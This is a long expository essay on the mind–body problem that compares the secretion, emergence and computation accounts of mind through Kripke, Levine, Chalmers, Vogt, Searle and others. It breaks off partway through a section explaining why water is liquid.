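# Excretion, emergence and computation: three accounts of how matter could give rise to mind, and the explanatory gap

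## The question, and what an explanation of mind would have to do

The mind–body problem is the question of how mental life, which includes thinking, perceiving and feeling pain, relates to physical processes in the body, especially the brain. Materialists (many writers now say physicalists) hold that everything is physical, including minds. Others hold only that minds arise from physical systems, and leave open whether minds are themselves physical. People on both sides have used three comparisons to describe the relation: the brain gives off mind as a gland gives off a fluid; mind emerges from the brain's parts as wetness emerges from hydrogen and oxygen; or mind is a program, and the brain is the machine that runs it.

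Each comparison stands for a different relation. The first is causation. The liver makes bile, which is a separate substance that leaves the organ. If brains produced minds this way, a mind would be a separate thing from the brain, and it would make sense to ask what it consists of and where it goes. The second relation is composition. Water is made up of hydrogen and oxygen, and enough water molecules moving about at room temperature are wet without anything else being added. The third is implementation. A computer implements a program when its physical states follow one another in a pattern that matches the program's steps. A machine with quite different parts could implement the same program, so on this comparison, mind is a process and brain tissue is one way of carrying it out.

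Causing something is different from being it. In *Naming and Necessity*, the American philosopher Saul Kripke (1980) asked what God would have to do to create heat. God would only have to set molecules moving, because heat is that motion. To make the motion feel warm to someone, He would also have to create a creature with sensations. Kripke noted that a philosopher who says pain is a brain state claims that the two are one thing, which is a stronger claim than that the brain state produces the pain. Anyone who compares the brain to a gland makes only the weaker claim.

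### Aboutness and feeling

"Mind" covers at least two things that need explaining. One is intentionality, which here means that a thought or symbol is about something, not that an action is done on purpose. When a person worries about the cost of living in San Francisco, the thought is about something and can be true or false. People can even think about El Dorado, a city that never existed, and it is not obvious how any arrangement of matter could be about something that doesn't exist.

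Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like to be in a mental state such as pain. It is narrower than sensing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) gives the example of a person in dreamless sleep, who still senses and adjusts the position of their limbs, though this presumably feels like nothing to them.

Philosophers have mostly worked on the two problems separately. Joseph Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* (1993), calls this a strategy of divide and conquer and credits it with most of the recent progress on intentionality. The separation is useful for thinking about machines. People who argue over whether a computer understands the sentences it prints are mostly arguing about intentionality, that is, whether the symbols mean anything to the computer or only to its users. Whether it feels like anything to be the computer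 is a separate question. Block (1995), in *Qualia*, asks this about a robot whose computations are identical to a human being's. Such a robot should be possible in principle if cognitive scientists are right that computation can describe people.

Some philosophers deny that aboutness and experience are separate problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a theory on which all aboutness derives at least partly from experience. If so, a machine without experience could at most get its meanings from creatures that have it. Levine suspects a different link, that a good theory of how thoughts get their content ought to explain why our thoughts about our own feelings fit so badly into physical science. Even so, a theorist could explain how a symbol comes to stand for San Francisco without explaining why a toothache hurts. The explanatory gap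 is the failure of a physical or functional account to answer the second question, why a state should feel as it does or feel like anything.

### Reductive explanation in two steps

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), David Chalmers uses the explanation of the gene as a successful case to compare with attempts to explain experience. A gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it from one generation to the next, so biologists explained the gene when they discovered that DNA does this. Someone who accepted all this and still asked why DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene".

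The pattern has two steps. The investigator first defines the phenomenon by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, and then finds out in the laboratory what fills that role. The first step is largely a matter of clarifying a concept, though Levine hedges on whether reflection alone is enough. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong had already built a materialist theory of mind on this plan in 1968. He analysed a mental state as whatever is apt to be the effect of certain stimuli and the cause of certain behaviour, and then identified it with the brain state that fits the description.

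In *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*, Seeger sets out the structure of a reductive explanation of a phenomenon A in terms of its physical basis B. Analysis shows that A is whatever has the features F, G and H; science shows that B has these features because of the basic laws of nature; so wherever there is B, there is A. Levine's own example is the boiling of water. The standard is high, since a person who knew all the facts about B and had the concept of A should be unable to conceive of B without A. On Seeger's strict reading, "if B, then A" must be knowable from logic and concepts alone, a relation that philosophers call a priori entailment.

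Such explanations depend on definitions more than one might think. "Colourless" is not a term of chemistry, so nobody can derive the colourlessness of water from facts about molecules without first restating it as a fact about how a substance reflects light. Critics object that working scientists seldom deduce anything in this way. Seeger replies that Levine needs only to claim that such explanations are possible in principle. Seeger takes more seriously the objection that a world could be entirely physical even if its inhabitants could not explain everything in it.

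### From Kripke's identities to Levine's gap

Two statements carry the argument:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre, and in this literature they stand for whatever physical process turns out to underlie pain. Kripke admitted that he knew virtually nothing about them.

Kripke's own argument starts from rigid designators, expressions that pick out the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, since someone else might have invented them. If two rigid designators pick out the same thing, they do so in every situation where it exists, so a true identity statement between them is necessarily true. Kripke holds that "heat", "pain" and their scientific counterparts are all rigid, so the statements identifying heat with molecular motion and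 pain with C-fibre activity must be necessarily true if they are true at all. Yet both seem as though they could have been false, because people seem able to imagine heat without moving molecules and pain without C-fibres.

Kripke can explain the appearance away in the case of heat. People are really imagining some other phenomenon that causes the same sensation of warmth, which is possible but would not be heat. He sees no similar explanation for pain, because a state that feels exactly like pain is pain. A person who imagines the feeling without C-fibres has therefore imagined pain without C-fibres. Kripke concludes that this counts heavily against the usual kinds of materialism.

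Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, keeps the contrast but does not follow Kripke in concluding that the pain statement is false. He doubts that what people can imagine settles what is possible, since it depends on what they know and how they think. He asks instead why the pain statement still seems contingent when the other no longer does, and answers that the two differ in how much they explain.

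Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as something that makes the mercury in thermometers expand and some gases rise, and that gives us sensations of warmth. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could do these things. Since the notion of heat included nothing beyond this role, nothing is left to explain once we know the mechanism.

The same procedure explains only part of our notion of pain. It can explain pain's role, which is to alert a person to damage and make them try to escape it. When a sharp piece of metal goes through the skin, it excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres set off the mechanisms of avoidance. But the notion of pain also includes how pain feels, and Levine finds nothing in the firing of C-fibres that makes this feeling a better match for it than some other feeling. This leaves unexplained, he writes, "why pain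 should feel the way it does". He makes a similar point about colour. He calls the physical story behind seeing red R and the story behind seeing green G, and observes that one can imagine G underlying the look of a ripe apple just as easily as R. Levine thinks Kripke's intuition arises because we can imagine two things separately when the connection between them seems arbitrary.

Levine agrees with the obvious objection that physics does not explain why moving molecules should feel warm. But felt warmth is an experience, so this is another instance of the problem about pain and not a flaw in the explanation of heat.

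He doesn't think functionalism avoids the problem either. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, so they need not tie pain to C-fibres. But if we replace "the firing of C-fibres" with "functional state F", it still makes sense to ask why being in F should feel like pain.

A materialist might answer that explanation has to stop somewhere, since physicists accept the gravitational constant without deriving it from anything deeper. Levine agrees that the constant is a brute fact, but he finds it odd that psychology should contain brute facts too, because only highly organised physical systems have minds. We expect arbitrary facts at the most basic level of nature, and materialists in particular should expect mechanisms to explain everything above that level. Levine concedes that he has no theory of what makes something intelligible,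 so this part of his case depends on a judgement about where explanation may reasonably end.

The explanatory gap makes it hard to tell whether a creature built differently from us feels pain as we do. Levine imagines aliens who behave as people in pain do, but whose nervous systems are hydraulic, with "D-valves" that open where human C-fibres fire. If we understood why C-fibre firing hurts, we would know which of its properties matter and could check the aliens for them. Without that understanding, we could not determine from any evidence whether pain is only C-fibre firing or can also be the opening of D-valves. We would face the same difficulty with a computer that behaved this way.

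Levine states that his argument cannot show materialism to be false, and it leaves open the possibility that pain simply is the firing of C-fibres. In 1993 he added a reason for siding with the materialists, which is that it would be hard to understand how feelings cause behaviour if they were not physical. But he objects that materialists have not made their identity statements intelligible.

In *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap* (2022), Katalin Farkas reads Levine's 1983 paper as asking why a physical state comes with one feeling rather than another. She points out that this is separate from the question of why some physical processes come with any feeling at all. She thinks Levine's question can be answered if we compare the feeling with the role the state plays, rather than with C-fibres. Pain is unpleasant, so it is no surprise that people avoid it. It has a felt location,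 which directs attention to the injured part, and it is usually worse when the damage is worse. A smell of petrol could do none of this. Her reply seems right about pain, and it weakens the suggestion that any feeling could go with any role. But it assumes, as Farkas acknowledges, that there are feelings to match with roles, so it leaves open the harder question of why anything is felt at all. For example, the brain apparently guides some movements by sight without any experience, and her strategy does not explain why other visual processing involves experience.

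### The hard problem, and a test for the three accounts

Chalmers made this question famous as the hard problem of consciousness. He contrasts it with the "easy" problems of explaining how a system discriminates stimuli, integrates information, directs attention or reports on its own states. These are only relatively easy, since he allows a century or two for the details. But each requires explaining how a system performs a function, and the two-step method suits such tasks. Once all the functions are explained, one can still ask why performing them comes with experience. Unlike asking why DNA is a gene, this question involves no mistake about words. Chalmers uses Levine's term "explanatory gap" for the gap between the functions and experience, but he goes further than Levine and concludes from it that physicalism is false.

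We can therefore ask of any account of mind what it explains and whether it tells us why anything is felt. Someone who holds that the brain gives off mind has to say what the product is and how the brain makes it, as a physiologist can for bile, and then why something made that way should feel like anything. Those who compare mind to the wetness of water, which follows from facts about molecules, have to show that experience follows from facts about neurons in the same way, or else say in what other sense it emerges. Computation is well suited to Chalmers's easy problems, because a program specifies, step by step, how to perform a function. Anyone who wants the computational account to cover experience as well has to explain why running the right program should involve any feeling, such as pain.

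## The view that the brain gives off mind as a gland gives off a fluid

The comparison between thought and a bodily fluid comes from physicians and naturalists who wanted to study the mind as they studied digestion or breathing. None of its well-known users meant that thought is literally a fluid, and "excretion view" is mostly a critics' label for crude materialism. But the comparison contains a serious claim, that a mind depends on a particular kind of matter. Philosophers debated that claim again in the 1980s, using milk instead of bile as the comparison.

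### What Cabanis and Vogt wrote

Many writers credit the French physician Pierre Cabanis with the line that the brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile, which paraphrases a passage in his *Rapports du physique et du moral de l'homme* (1802), a book on the relations between body and mind. Cabanis wrote that we should regard the brain as an organ whose special task is to produce thought, just as the stomach and intestines digest food and the liver filters bile. He argued that because food enters the stomach with one set of qualities and leaves with another, we conclude that the stomach has changed it. In the same way, disconnected impressions reach the brain through the nerves, and the brain sends them back as ideas, which people express in gestures, speech and writing. Cabanis concluded that the brain in a sense digests impressions and secretes thought.

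Cabanis did speak of secretion, but his main model was digestion, in which an organ works on something that comes from outside. He also used the comparison to answer the objection that nobody knew how the brain produced thought. Nobody knew how the stomach digested food either, he replied, yet nobody doubted that it did. This was a reasonable answer in 1802, but physiologists have since explained digestion, and anyone who gives the same answer today is betting that they will one day explain thought too.

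The German zoologist Carl Vogt made the comparison notorious in 1847, in his *Physiological Letters*. He wrote that all the activities we attribute to the soul are only functions of the brain's substance. He added, warning that he was putting it crudely, that thoughts have about the same relation to the brain as bile has to the liver or urine to the kidneys. People often quote him as writing that the brain secretes thought, but neither of the two English translations in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Carl Vogt* uses the verb "secrete".

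A gland secretes when it releases a substance the body uses, such as bile, which helps to break up fat in the intestine. An organ excretes when it gets rid of something the body does not need, such as the urea that the kidneys remove from the blood and pass out in urine. Bile also carries some waste out of the body, so it is partly an excretion. The difference did not matter to Vogt, who only wanted to say that there is no thought without a brain, but it matters to anyone who asks what thoughts do. If thought is like bile, it serves a function after the brain produces it, which it would not do if it were like urine.

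### The case for the comparison

Mental life depends on the brain in a way that it doesn't depend on any other organ. Emil du Bois-Reymond, a Berlin physiologist who discovered that nerves transmit signals electrically, reviewed the evidence in a popular lecture, "The Seat of the Soul", in 1884 and 1885. The historian Gabriel Finkelstein reconstructs the lecture from notes and newspaper reports in *Emil du Bois-Reymond on "The Seat of the Soul"* (2014). Du Bois-Reymond told his audiences that inflammation of the brain causes delirium and that pressure on it causes fainting. The French physician Paul Broca had found that damage to the left frontal lobe impairs speech. Hermann Munk, a former student of du Bois-Reymond, had produced two kinds of blindness in dogs and monkeys by damaging the lobes at the back of the brain. Some animals could not see at all, while others could see things but no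 longer recognised them.

Injuries to other organs don't separate mental abilities from one another in this way. A failing liver can cause confusion, but it does so by letting toxins build up in the blood and reach the brain.

Mental life also varies with the brain's chemistry. Surgeons began to use ether as an anaesthetic in 1846 and chloroform in 1847, the year of Vogt's sentence. Breathing either vapour for a few minutes can abolish pain and then consciousness, and both come back as the drug leaves the body. This fits the comparison with a gland well, because a gland's output also depends on the chemicals that reach it.

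Vogt also argued that we don't need a soul to explain thought. He thought it nonsense to suppose that a soul uses the brain as an instrument, since we would then have to suppose a special soul for every other function of the body. Physiologists do not posit a soul that uses the liver to make bile, so by his reasoning they should not posit one that uses the brain to think.

A believer in souls can answer that thinking is unlike the body's other functions and needs a different explanation, but that is the point in dispute. The evidence from injuries and drugs does not settle the matter either, because if a soul uses the brain to think, damage to the brain should also impair thinking. The American psychologist William James similarly suggested in *Human Immortality* (1898) that the brain might transmit thought, as a prism transmits light, rather than produce it. Vogt's side still has the simpler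 theory. The more kinds of mental change we can trace to changes in the brain, the less we need a separate soul to explain them, and nobody has independent evidence of a source from which the brain could be transmitting thought. But simplicity favours any view on which minds depend on brains, so it gives no special support to the idea that the mind is a product.

### Objections from Büchner and James

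Ludwig Büchner, a German physician, was as firm a materialist as Vogt, but he rejected the comparison. In *Force and Matter* (1855), he objected that bile and urine are substances we can see, touch and weigh, whereas thought is not a substance. He preferred to compare the brain to a steam engine. The engine's motion is the combined effect of its parts, not a substance. The engine also gives off steam, which is matter, but the steam is a by-product and not the engine's purpose. On Büchner's view, thought corresponds to the engine's motion, and comparing it with urine wrongly treats it as a by-product like the steam.

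Vogt had come close to saying this himself. He began his sentence by calling mental activities functions of the brain, and an organ's function is what it does. One of the liver's functions is to secrete bile, but the bile itself is not a function. A careful version of the comparison would therefore say that thinking is to the brain as secreting is to the liver. This avoids Büchner's objection but removes the idea of a product, which made the comparison distinctive. People who compare the mind to wetness or to a program also accept the only remaining claim, that thinking is something the brain does.

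James pointed out in *Principles of Psychology* (1890) that the brain's true counterparts to urine and bile are not thoughts but substances it releases into the blood, which he listed as cholesterin, creatin and xanthin. With respect to these substances, he wrote, the brain is a ductless gland. But he knew of nothing in the activity of the liver or kidneys that resembles the stream of thought accompanying the brain's material secretions.

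Later discoveries have strengthened this objection. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, makes the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, which enter the blood through the pituitary gland. Nerve cells release neurotransmitters, chemicals that act on other nerve cells. Parts of the brain therefore literally secrete substances that chemists can identify. Some of these substances have large effects on mood and attention. This supports Vogt's claim that thought depends on the chemistry of the brain, but it doesn't show that thought is one of them.

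One would also expect more glandular tissue of the same kind to yield more of the product, but du Bois-Reymond warned his audiences that thought does not follow the weight of the brain. The anatomist Rudolph Wagner had found that the brain of a labourer he considered dull weighed more than that of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. Weight relative to the body was no better a guide, since a canary's brain makes up about a fifteenth of its body, which would rank the canary above the apes. How brain tissue is organised seems to matter more than how much of it there is. A defender of the comparison could reply that glands differ in quality too, but would then have to explain what quality means for tissue that produces thought.

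### Du Bois-Reymond on the limits of science

Du Bois-Reymond had made a more basic criticism in 1872, in "The Limits of Natural Knowledge", an address to the Congress of German Scientists and Physicians. He imagined scientists who knew a brain as completely as they could know any material system, including where every particle was and how it was moving. They would still find nothing in the brain except matter in motion. He could see no conceivable connection between such motions and facts like feeling pain, smelling roses or seeing red. "The movements of the cerebral molecules are like a dumb show," he said, in Finkelstein's translation. His conclusion was *ignorabimus*, Latin for "we shall not know".

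Du Bois-Reymond discussed Vogt's sentence in the same address. He did not object to its coarseness or to the idea that mental activity results from material conditions in the brain. He thought Vogt was wrong to suggest that we could understand thought from the structure of the brain as we can understand secretion from the structure of a gland.

Du Bois-Reymond's objection would apply even if Büchner and James had been wrong to deny that thought is the kind of thing that can be secreted. He held that knowing everything about the organ would not explain its product. His objection is close to the explanatory gap that Levine described more than a century later, but he was more pessimistic than Levine and announced that no future science of matter would close the gap.

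Du Bois-Reymond supported the prediction with an image from the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking around inside would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained perception. The image illustrates the problem well but is a weak argument. A visitor inside an enlarged mechanical calculator would also see only wheels turning, but a clever enough visitor could work out from them that the machine was doing long division. Du Bois-Reymond needed to show that experience could not follow from the brain's motions in the same way, and he relied largely on our inability to see how it could.

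Du Bois-Reymond's contemporaries disliked the conclusion. The German naturalist Ernst Haeckel called him a traitor and compared his *ignorabimus* to the claims of the Vatican. James complained that it was absurd for such scientists to deny being materialists merely because they found the mind's dependence on matter incomprehensible. His complaint has some merit, because someone can believe that the mind depends wholly on the brain and that we will never understand how. Du Bois-Reymond was willing to locate sensory and motor abilities in particular parts of the brain, but he would not say that a mind is nothing more than the brain's functions.

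### The problem of the idle product

If the mind is a product of the brain, it may have no effects of its own. On this view, now called epiphenomenalism, events in the brain cause experiences, but experiences never cause anything, including movements of the body. When a person touches a hot pan, the same activity in the nervous system causes both the pain and the withdrawal of the hand, and the hand would have moved in the same way without the pain.

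The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave the best-known defence of the view in his 1874 address *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. He described a frog that had lost the front part of its brain. When he slowly turned over the hand it was sitting on, the frog delicately shifted its feet until it sat on the other side. Huxley reasoned that if a frog can do this without consciousness, consciousness may not be what controls an intact frog either. He thought that animals do have feelings, but that their consciousness accompanies the working of the body as a steam whistle accompanies the working of a locomotive, without influencing the machinery. He believed the same was true of humans, so that the feeling of willing an action is a sign of the brain state that causes the action, not the cause itself.

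The frog is weaker evidence than Huxley needed. It shows at most that an animal can make some well-adjusted movements unconsciously, and consciousness could still affect behaviour when it is present. His other examples have the same limitation, including a French soldier with a head wound who had spells in which he walked, smoked and ate while apparently feeling nothing. People who can do routine things without attention may still need consciousness for unfamiliar ones.

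The whistle also affects the engine, because it uses steam from the boiler that could otherwise help pull the train. Physical products in general have physical effects. Removing urine, for example, keeps the blood in the right condition. The comparison with a gland therefore suggests epiphenomenalism, by presenting the mind as something separate from the brain's activity, but does not by itself imply it. If we add that physical causes already account for everything the body does, there is nothing left for a separate, non-physical product to do.

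This is a serious problem for epiphenomenalism. We ordinarily believe that people see a dentist because their teeth hurt and say "I am in pain" because they feel pain. If epiphenomenalism is true, both beliefs are false. James added an argument from evolution in the *Principles*. He noticed that harmful things like burns generally feel bad and useful things like eating generally feel good. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not have favoured creatures whose feelings matched up in this way, and burns could just as easily have felt pleasant. An epiphenomenalist can reply that selection favoured certain brain states and that these states happen to cause fitting feelings, but this treats the fit as a coincidence.

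Those who still hold that the mind is a product of the brain could instead say that it acts back on the brain. If this product is not physical, some nerve cells should do things that no physical cause accounts for, and physiologists have not found any that do. If it is physical, scientists should in principle be able to detect it and say what it is. Critics made this last demand of the American philosopher John Searle in 1980.

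### Searle's milk and Pylyshyn's titration

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. His main argument was a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. Near the end of the paper, he wrote that intentionality is as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on the specific biochemistry of its origins. Nobody expects to get milk or sugar from a computer simulation of these processes, so he asked why anyone should expect to get a mind by simulating a brain.

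In his reply to the commentaries published with the paper, Searle said he found strong AI extreme because it treats cognition as completely independent of the biochemistry from which it arose. It makes this claim about no other specifically biological process, such as cell division, digestion or lactation. Searle found this incredible, but he accepted that calling a thesis incredible does not refute it, and he relied on the thought experiment for the refutation.

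The Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, one of the commentators, could not see why the example of lactation was relevant. Lactation produces milk, a substance defined by its physical and chemical properties. Intentionality does not seem to be like this. Pylyshyn asked whether Searle was proposing that intentionality is a substance the brain secretes, so that one could test for it by titrating brain tissue. Chemists titrate a solution to find out how much of a substance it contains, adding measured amounts of a second chemical until a reaction is complete. It is hard to see how such a test could show whether a thought was about Paris.

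Pylyshyn also asked at what level the right kind of stuff is found. It might be groups of nerve cells, single cells, protein molecules or carbon atoms, but none of these refers to anything any more than a water pipe does. He added that chemists could make synthetic milk by a process quite different from the one in mammals. We can tell that synthetic milk is milk by checking its composition, without asking where it came from. We have no such check for intentionality, so even if someone built a machine with the right causal powers, Searle could not tell us how to recognise that it had produced intentionality.

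Much of this disagreement is about which bodily function resembles thinking. A mechanical pump can replace a heart because a heart is defined by what it does to the blood, not by what it is made of. Lactation is different, because a machine that did everything a breast does except release milk would not be lactating. Searle's examples are all processes in which the material of the product matters, and they support his conclusion only if thinking is such a process too. His opponents also need a reason to think that it is like pumping.

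The title of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The milk of human intentionality* (1980), a play on Lady Macbeth's "milk of human kindness", expressed his suspicion that Searle treated intentionality as a secretion. In a letter printed in The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett imagined a program on a silicon chip that took over everything the brain does to control the body, including what the person says about their own feelings. According to Dennett, Searle had admitted in conversation that this was possible in principle, but held that the body might still lack a mind if the chip lacked certain other causal powers of the brain. Dennett asked where the effects of these powers would show up. If they were physical, outsiders should be able to detect them, and if they were not, Searle was some sort of dualist. Dennett wrote that it sometimes seemed as if Searle took intentionality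 for "some marvelous fluid secreted by the brain", though he shrank from attributing such a silly view to him.

Searle had already denied this in 1980, writing that intentional states are states, processes and events, not a fluid. He repeated the denial in his answer to Dennett, saying that mental states are not "some extra juice secreted by the neurons". On his account, neural activity causes mental states, but they are also features of the brain itself, as liquidity is a feature of water. His critics had some excuse for the misreading, since the original paper called mental states "literally a product of the operation of the brain".

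Searle answered the question about hidden powers by saying that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed on different internal principles. Two systems could therefore behave alike although only one had mental states. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that behaviour settles whether a system has mental states, but it doesn't fully meet Dennett's challenge. An engineer can open the two locomotives and find a boiler in only one, but Searle could not say what the corresponding part of a brain would be. He conceded in 1980 that he did not know how the brain produces mental phenomena and that apparently nobody else did either.

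### What kind of product can be explained

Bile is an example of a bodily product that we can explain successfully. Liver cells convert cholesterol into bile acids. One side of a bile acid molecule mixes with water and the other with fat, so the molecules gather on the surface of fat droplets and stop the droplets from merging. Knowing this, we can see why bile helps us digest fat, and we can test a sample for bile. The explanation succeeds because everything we want to know about bile concerns what it is made of and what it does to other substances. The explanation has the two-step form that Chalmers found in the explanation of the gene.

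No comparable explanation is available for thought, because being about something is not a chemical property. Experience would remain unexplained even if the brain literally gave off mind as a gland gives off a fluid. If physiologists discovered a substance that the brain released whenever a person was in pain and at no other time, they could work out its formula, trace the cells that made it and perhaps design a drug to block it. They could still ask, as Levine did about C-fibres, why its presence should hurt, or feel like anything at all.

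The remaining claim in the comparison is that minds depend on a particular kind of matter, and perhaps on its specific chemistry. This could well be true, and if so, it would help us judge which other animals or machines have minds. But the claim is about where minds occur, and it doesn't explain why that kind of matter should give rise to them.

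## The view that mind emerges as wetness emerges from hydrogen and oxygen

Someone who thinks minds depend on brains, but doubts that a mind is a separate product, can instead call it a property of the whole brain. The usual comparison is with water. Hydrogen and oxygen, which are gases at room temperature, are not wet, and neither is a single water molecule, but a glass of water is.

### Mill and Huxley on water

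In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked whether causes that act together produce the sum of their separate effects. In mechanics they do. If one force pushes a body north while another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Chemistry seemed different, because Mill could find no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen in water except their combined weight. He called the laws of such combinations "heteropathic". The philosopher George Henry Lewes later coined the word "emergent" for cases like this (Rizi, 2025, *What is emergence, after all?*).

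Mill thought chemistry might one day become a deductive science. Chemists of his day had to mix substances to find out what they would get, but he expected them to discover how the properties of compounds depend on those of their elements. He was less hopeful about living things. However much we knew about gelatine and fibrin, he wrote, we could never deduce that a tongue made of them can taste, unless gelatine or fibrin could taste too. His reason was that a conclusion cannot contain a basic fact missing from the premises.

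Huxley, in *On The Physical Basis Of Life*, a lecture he gave in Edinburgh in 1868, used water to argue against vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special principle that other matter lacks. He observed that at the freezing point of water, hydrogen and oxygen are still gases, whereas water is a brittle solid that can form leaf-shaped frost. Yet nobody supposes that something called "aquosity" enters the hydrogen and oxygen and guides their particles into place. Huxley saw no better reason to suppose that "vitality" enters when plants make living matter from carbonic acid, water and nitrogenous salts. He compared vitalists to a character in an eighteenth-century satire who explained a roasting jack by its "meat-roasting quality".

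Huxley could not derive the properties of water from those of its elements. He lived "in the hope and in the faith" that physicists would one day do so, just as anyone can work out what a watch does from the shape and arrangement of its parts. In 1868 his comparison therefore relied partly on an explanation that did not yet exist, much as Cabanis's comparison with digestion did.

Huxley's argument was about life, not experience. Near the end he added that, if it was sound, his own thoughts must also be the expression of molecular changes in living matter. But he told his audience that he was no materialist, a remark included in the Pall Mall Gazette's 1869 summary, *Huxley on the Physical Basis of Life*. In a physiology textbook of 1866 he had written that consciousness appearing when nervous tissue is irritated is as unaccountable as the Djinn appearing when Aladdin rubs his lamp. Six years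 after the Edinburgh lecture he compared consciousness to a steam whistle. He evidently did not think the example of water had explained consciousness.

### Searle's version

Searle did apply the comparison to consciousness. He told Dennett that he thinks mental states are both caused by the brain and features of it. Many people think they cannot be both, because a cause and its effect should be separate things. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Searle replies with the examples of the liquidity of water, the transparency of glass and the solidity of a table. In each case, he thinks, the behaviour of small parts causes a feature of the system they make up. We cannot pick a molecule out of a glass of water and say that it is wet, just as we cannot point to a single neuron and say that it is thinking about our grandmother.

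Searle has also compared losing consciousness to freezing. When water turns to ice, nothing leaves the jar, but the molecules behave differently.

The word "cause" is slightly awkward here. Kripke's remark about heat also applies to liquidity. A God who had made water molecules that stay close together and slide past one another would not need to do anything more to make the water liquid. Liquidity is this behaviour on a larger scale, and it sounds odd to say that the behaviour causes itself. Searle needs a broad sense of "cause" in which facts about parts can bring about a fact about the whole at the same moment. People do talk this way, as when they say that a table is solid because its molecules are firmly bonded.

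Searle admits that his analogies are imperfect. He uses them to show that his view faces no logical obstacle, and he thinks that explaining how neurons cause consciousness may take a revolution in neurobiology. In *How to study consciousness scientifically*, Searle (1998) compares the explanation we lack with our account of the heart, which lets us see that when the heart contracts, blood must flow through the arteries. He guesses that if we had a similar account of how the brain causes consciousness, the connection would stop seeming arbitrary, as happened with life and electromagnetism. Others, such as McGinn in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, question whether the mind is related to the brain as liquidity is to molecules. Judging that dispute requires first knowing how water's liquidity is related to its molecules.

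### Weak emergence and the glider

An emergent property, in the broadest sense, is one that a whole has and its parts lack. Philosophers call emergence weak when the property follows in principle from the parts and their interactions, and strong when it does not. Some think experience is strongly emergent, but liquidity is a standard example of weak emergence.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives a stricter definition. He considers a system of many small parts whose states change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulation. Simulation means applying the rule repeatedly to work out each state from the one before. Many predictions don't require this. For example, a formula gives the position of a ball ten seconds after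 it is dropped in a vacuum, and one doesn't need to calculate its earlier positions.

Bedau illustrates the definition with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells, each of which is alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies. The diagram below shows a pattern called the glider over four steps, with # for a living cell.

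```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. On an otherwise empty grid it keeps travelling this way forever. The rule contains nothing about gliders or movement, and cells only switch between living and dead and never move. But anyone who applies the rule four times can see that the glider has to travel, so it would be a mistake to look for an additional force pushing it along.

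By Bedau's definition a lone glider hardly counts as weakly emergent, because after four steps we know its whole future and can stop simulating. His preferred example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five cells, which expands irregularly and throws off gliders and debris. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run the game, which showed that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau insists that even a being that could calculate far faster than we can would have to go through the steps, so the need to simulate doesn't come from human limitations.

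This definition may include too much. Simulation may be the only way to derive a random-looking scatter of living cells, but few people would call that scatter an emergent pattern. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* therefore also requires compressibility, a condition based partly on Dennett's work on patterns in the Game of Life. A compressible state has a description shorter than a list of what every cell is doing. Gliders pass this test easily, since "a glider heading down and to the right" replaces a long list of cells. On either definition, the rule and the starting cells determine everything the larger patterns do.

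### Why water is liquid

A water molecule consists of an oxygen atom with two hydrogen atoms attached at an angle of about 104.5 degrees. The oxygen pulls the shared electrons towards itself, so its side of the molecule has a slight negative charge and the hydrogen atoms have slight positive charges. This uneven charge makes the molecule polar. Opposite charges attract, so a hydrogen atom in one molecule and the oxygen atom in another pull towards each other, an attraction called a hydrogen bond.

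Breaking the hydrogen bonds in water takes roughly 20 kilojoules per mole of bonds (a mole is about 6 × 10²³). The energy of random thermal motion is of the order of RT, where R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 25 °C:

RT = 8.3 J/(mol·K) × 298 K ≈ 2.5 kJ/mol

Breaking a hydrogen bond therefore takes about eight times the typical thermal energy. Each molecule usually has three or four of these bonds at once, so most molecules cannot escape as a gas. But a typical bond lasts only about a trillionth of a second, because some molecules have much more energy than average and a molecule can also exchange one partner for another as it turns. The bonds inside each molecule are much stronger. They take about 460 kilojoules per mole to break, so ordinary thermal motion leaves the molecules intact.

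The molecules therefore stay close together while constantly changing neighbours. On a larger scale, water keeps its volume but flows and takes the shape of its container, as liquids do. Methane shows how much the hydrogen bonds matter. Its molecules weigh nearly as much as water molecules, but they are not polar and form no hydrogen bonds, so methane boils at about −161 °C.

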